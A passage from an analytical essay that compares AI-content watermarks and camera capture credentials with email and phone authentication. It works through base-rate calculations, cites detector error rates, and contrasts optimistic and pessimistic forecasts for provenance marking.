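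Better marking by honest companies makes this problem worse. If they marked 95 percent of synthetic pictures, the average chance that an unmarked picture was synthetic would fall to about 0.6 percent, and an unmarked fake would seem even more likely to be real. Explaining the system to viewers may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on credibility warnings in which participants found items without a warning more credible, even after learning how the labelling worked.

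Text watermarks give less reassurance because detectors miss more. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. Their detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked texts and caught 39 percent of marked 200-token passages. If 100 of 1,000 such passages were AI-written and marked, and people wrote the other 900, the detector would flag 39 of the AI passages and 9 of the human ones. A passage it didn't flag would still have a 6.4 percent chance of being AI-written, and nearly one in five flagged passages would be written by a person. A company's own detector may do better.

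Capture credentials work the other way round, because real photographs carry them and synthetic pictures don't. If k is the share of real photographs with a credential, and nobody forges one:

chance that a picture without a credential is synthetic = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − k))

| Real photographs with a credential | Real photographs without one, out of 900 | Chance that a picture without one is synthetic |
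|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 10.1% |
| 54% | 414 | 19.5% |
| 95% | 45 | 69% |

At 1 percent coverage, a missing credential is almost no help in judging whether a picture is synthetic. A platform that refused every picture without one would block 891 real photographs to stop 100 synthetic pictures. The coverage in the middle row is close to the share of US phone calls that now arrive signed, and at that level the platform would still block about four real photographs for each synthetic picture. Even at 95 percent coverage, nearly a third of the pictures it blocked would be real.

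The share of pictures that are synthetic matters as much as coverage. If half of all pictures were synthetic, a picture with no credential would have a 68 percent chance of being synthetic, even with coverage of only 54 percent.

Refusing unsigned pictures therefore makes sense only where coverage is almost complete or fakes are very common. A newspaper can achieve nearly complete coverage of its own photographers by issuing their cameras, but a social network can't control which cameras its users have. The 45 real photographs in the last row might come from people with old phones, or from people who removed the record to protect someone.

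Gupta warns that if an interface treated missing credentials as suspicious, it would flag almost the whole web, and users would learn to ignore it within a week. He wants interfaces to tell viewers something when a credential is present and show nothing when it is absent. This is the right rule for now, but Susser and colleagues note that people can remove metadata freely unless checkers treat its absence as suspicious, and that checkers can do so fairly only if real content carries metadata too.

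### Marks that deceivers want and marks they avoid

On a mailing list for network operators, Barry Shein (2025) recalled asking at a 2003 spam conference at MIT whether criminals would learn to authenticate their email. He recalled being told that of course they would, and that reputation systems would then deal with them.

Spammers published SPF records, and robocallers later got their calls signed. In the first half of 2025, more than half of the scam calls to decoy numbers run by TNS had an A-level attestation. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2024), which compared several sources of data on unwanted calls, also found that robocallers had adapted to signing, although unsolicited calls were slowly declining.

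People who make deceptive fakes want to avoid an AI-origin mark. Susser and colleagues call AI watermarks "functionally opposite to digital signatures", since they should survive alteration and be hard to remove. Spammers never needed to remove a DKIM signature from their own mail, because they could leave it off. The failed laws that required spammers to label their messages are a closer precedent than DKIM.

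An AI-origin mark is therefore most useful when a checker finds one. Few people have a reason to fake it, apart from someone who wants to discredit a real photograph. The AI company also knows first-hand what it is marking, because it generated the content, while a phone company often lacks that knowledge about a call. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, compares a signed call from an unchecked customer to a box that has an unfakeable quality label but that nobody has looked inside.

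The telephone record applies much more directly to capture credentials, because forgers want them. They will look for an approved camera that can be tricked, like the Nikon that Horshack tricked, or for an issuer with low standards. Camera makers and certificate issuers need to test devices before approving them and revoke certificates quickly, and verification tools need to check for revocations.

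Reputation, the remedy proposed to Shein, is harder to use with cameras. A mailbox provider can learn that one domain sends spam and block it. But Google's Pixel phones use a new certificate for every photograph so that strangers can't link a photographer's pictures to one another. This also means a checking tool can't recognise a dishonest photographer from one picture to the next. The tool can distrust the whole phone model, but that would penalise every honest owner.

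### Differences that weaken the comparison

A telephone token has to work for about a minute and an email signature for a few days, but a photograph may be evidence decades later. A reader's comment on the flyingpenguin post warns that computers may eventually break today's keys, so that forgers could make "historical" pictures with valid credentials. The risk is real, since 512-bit DKIM keys have already become cheap to crack. The forger would also have to break a time-stamping authority's key, because an honest authority would not issue a time-stamp for a past year. Archives can protect old files by adding new time-stamps with stronger keys before the old keys weaken.

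Dave Crocker, an editor of the DKIM standard, wrote in a mailing list post that DKIM was never meant to survive re-posting by mailing lists. Such alteration was an awkward exception for email, but it is routine for media because people crop pictures and platforms compress them.

**Many generators run on private computers.** A robocaller needs a phone company to put the call onto the network, and the FCC can cut that company off. Someone who makes a picture with an open model needs no company's help until he posts it. Susser and colleagues argue that persuading a few large AI companies would get a significant fraction of all synthetic content marked, and that self-hosted models would contribute only "trace amounts" by comparison. This is a reasonable argument about volume, but one deceptive picture from a private computer can do more harm than a large number of harmless, marked pictures.

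Phone numbers and domains have registered holders, so a checker can ask whether the sender has the right to use one, but nobody assigns names to pictures. A C2PA signature usually identifies the maker of a camera or program, which isn't what most readers want to know. In *C2PA For Social Media* (2025), Bray proposes that websites sign pictures with the certificates they already use for encrypted connections, so that a picture posted on hotpix.example would carry that site's signature. He expects the objection that the site isn't a verified news publisher, but a DKIM signature also identifies only a domain name. A bigger obstacle is that tools that accept only the issuers on C2PA's official list would not treat the signature as trusted.

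Researchers can count DMARC records because domain owners publish them, but nobody outside an AI company can tell how much of its text carries a watermark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out that a company has good reason to switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code, and that no company discloses whether it does. In their tests, the detector did little better than chance on watermarked code. They want companies to release matched samples with and without the watermark and to open their key management to auditors.

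### Differences that favour media

A phone call may pass through several companies, any of which can drop the token, whereas a photograph usually goes straight from a phone or computer to a platform that stores and displays it. That platform can therefore preserve and check marks without persuading other companies to upgrade, and a handful of platforms could do this for billions of people.

Media can also carry two kinds of mark, signed metadata and watermarks. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) names three properties that a good mark needs: nobody else can forge it, it survives ordinary changes, and anyone can check it. A watermark can survive ordinary changes that signed metadata does not.

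Unlike a telephone call, a picture can carry a second mark in case the first is lost. If 40 percent of manifests reach the viewer, detectors can read 80 percent of watermarks, and the losses are independent, both marks fail for 12 percent of pictures (60 percent × 20 percent) and the other 88 percent still have at least one. The losses are not independent when someone removes both marks on purpose or uses a generator that adds neither.

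Weak marks can also help a platform estimate how much of its content is synthetic. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which shows how common it is without identifying who has it. If a platform finds a watermark in 6.7 percent of a random sample of pictures, and knows that AI companies mark 67 percent of synthetic pictures, it can estimate that 10 percent are synthetic. A viewer needs that share for the missing-mark calculation. If the platform doesn't know the marking rate, it can only conclude that at least 6.7 percent are synthetic. Uploaders have less reason to evade this kind of count, because nobody loses reach or gets banned over it.

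### The cases for optimism and pessimism

The optimistic case is that marking AI-generated media will follow the path of email authentication and HTTPS, but faster. Fastmail describes HTTPS as moving from a best practice to an expectation and then to infrastructure, and sees email authentication going the same way. AI-generated media has legal deadlines that email never had, and a few companies control most of the generators and platforms. Some of the remaining failures are also easy to fix, such as a platform reading one metadata field but not another.

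In the pessimistic case, companies will do only what others can check. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that firms have strong incentives to comply symbolically or minimally, since announcing a watermark improves their reputation at low cost even if nobody can verify it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday likewise warn that watermarking could become an empty "compliance ritual". People who want to deceive would use open models, remove marks, or trick a camera into signing deceptive content.

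None of these authors makes forecasts this specific, but their arguments lead to different expectations:

| Year | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Large platforms label at least nine in ten test files from the main AI companies, and downloaded copies keep their manifests. A reporter can query most companies' detectors at once. | Platforms announce billions more labels, but some still miss most files from other companies' tools. Detectors exist but fail after ordinary edits. |
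| 2028 | Most new phones sign photographs by default, and news agencies refuse unsigned pictures from their own staff. | Cheap devices meet the legal minimum and sign fakes. Politicians dismiss real photographs from older phones because they have no credential. |

Even in the optimistic case, platforms couldn't refuse unsigned pictures by the end of 2028. Suppose that every phone sold from January 2028 signs its photographs, that people replace their phones every four years, and that older phones sign nothing. By that December, about a quarter of new photographs would be signed. If 10 percent of pictures were synthetic, an unsigned picture would have only a 13 percent chance of being synthetic.

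Audits that use files from the main AI companies can't settle the argument, because the pessimists could accept a 95 percent labelling rate and still expect deceptive fakes to go unlabelled. A better test would take fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed and measure what share had a readable mark when they were first posted. If that share stayed near zero through 2027 while the platforms' labelling rates rose, marking would be working for ordinary AI content, as the optimists expect, but not for deceptive fakes.
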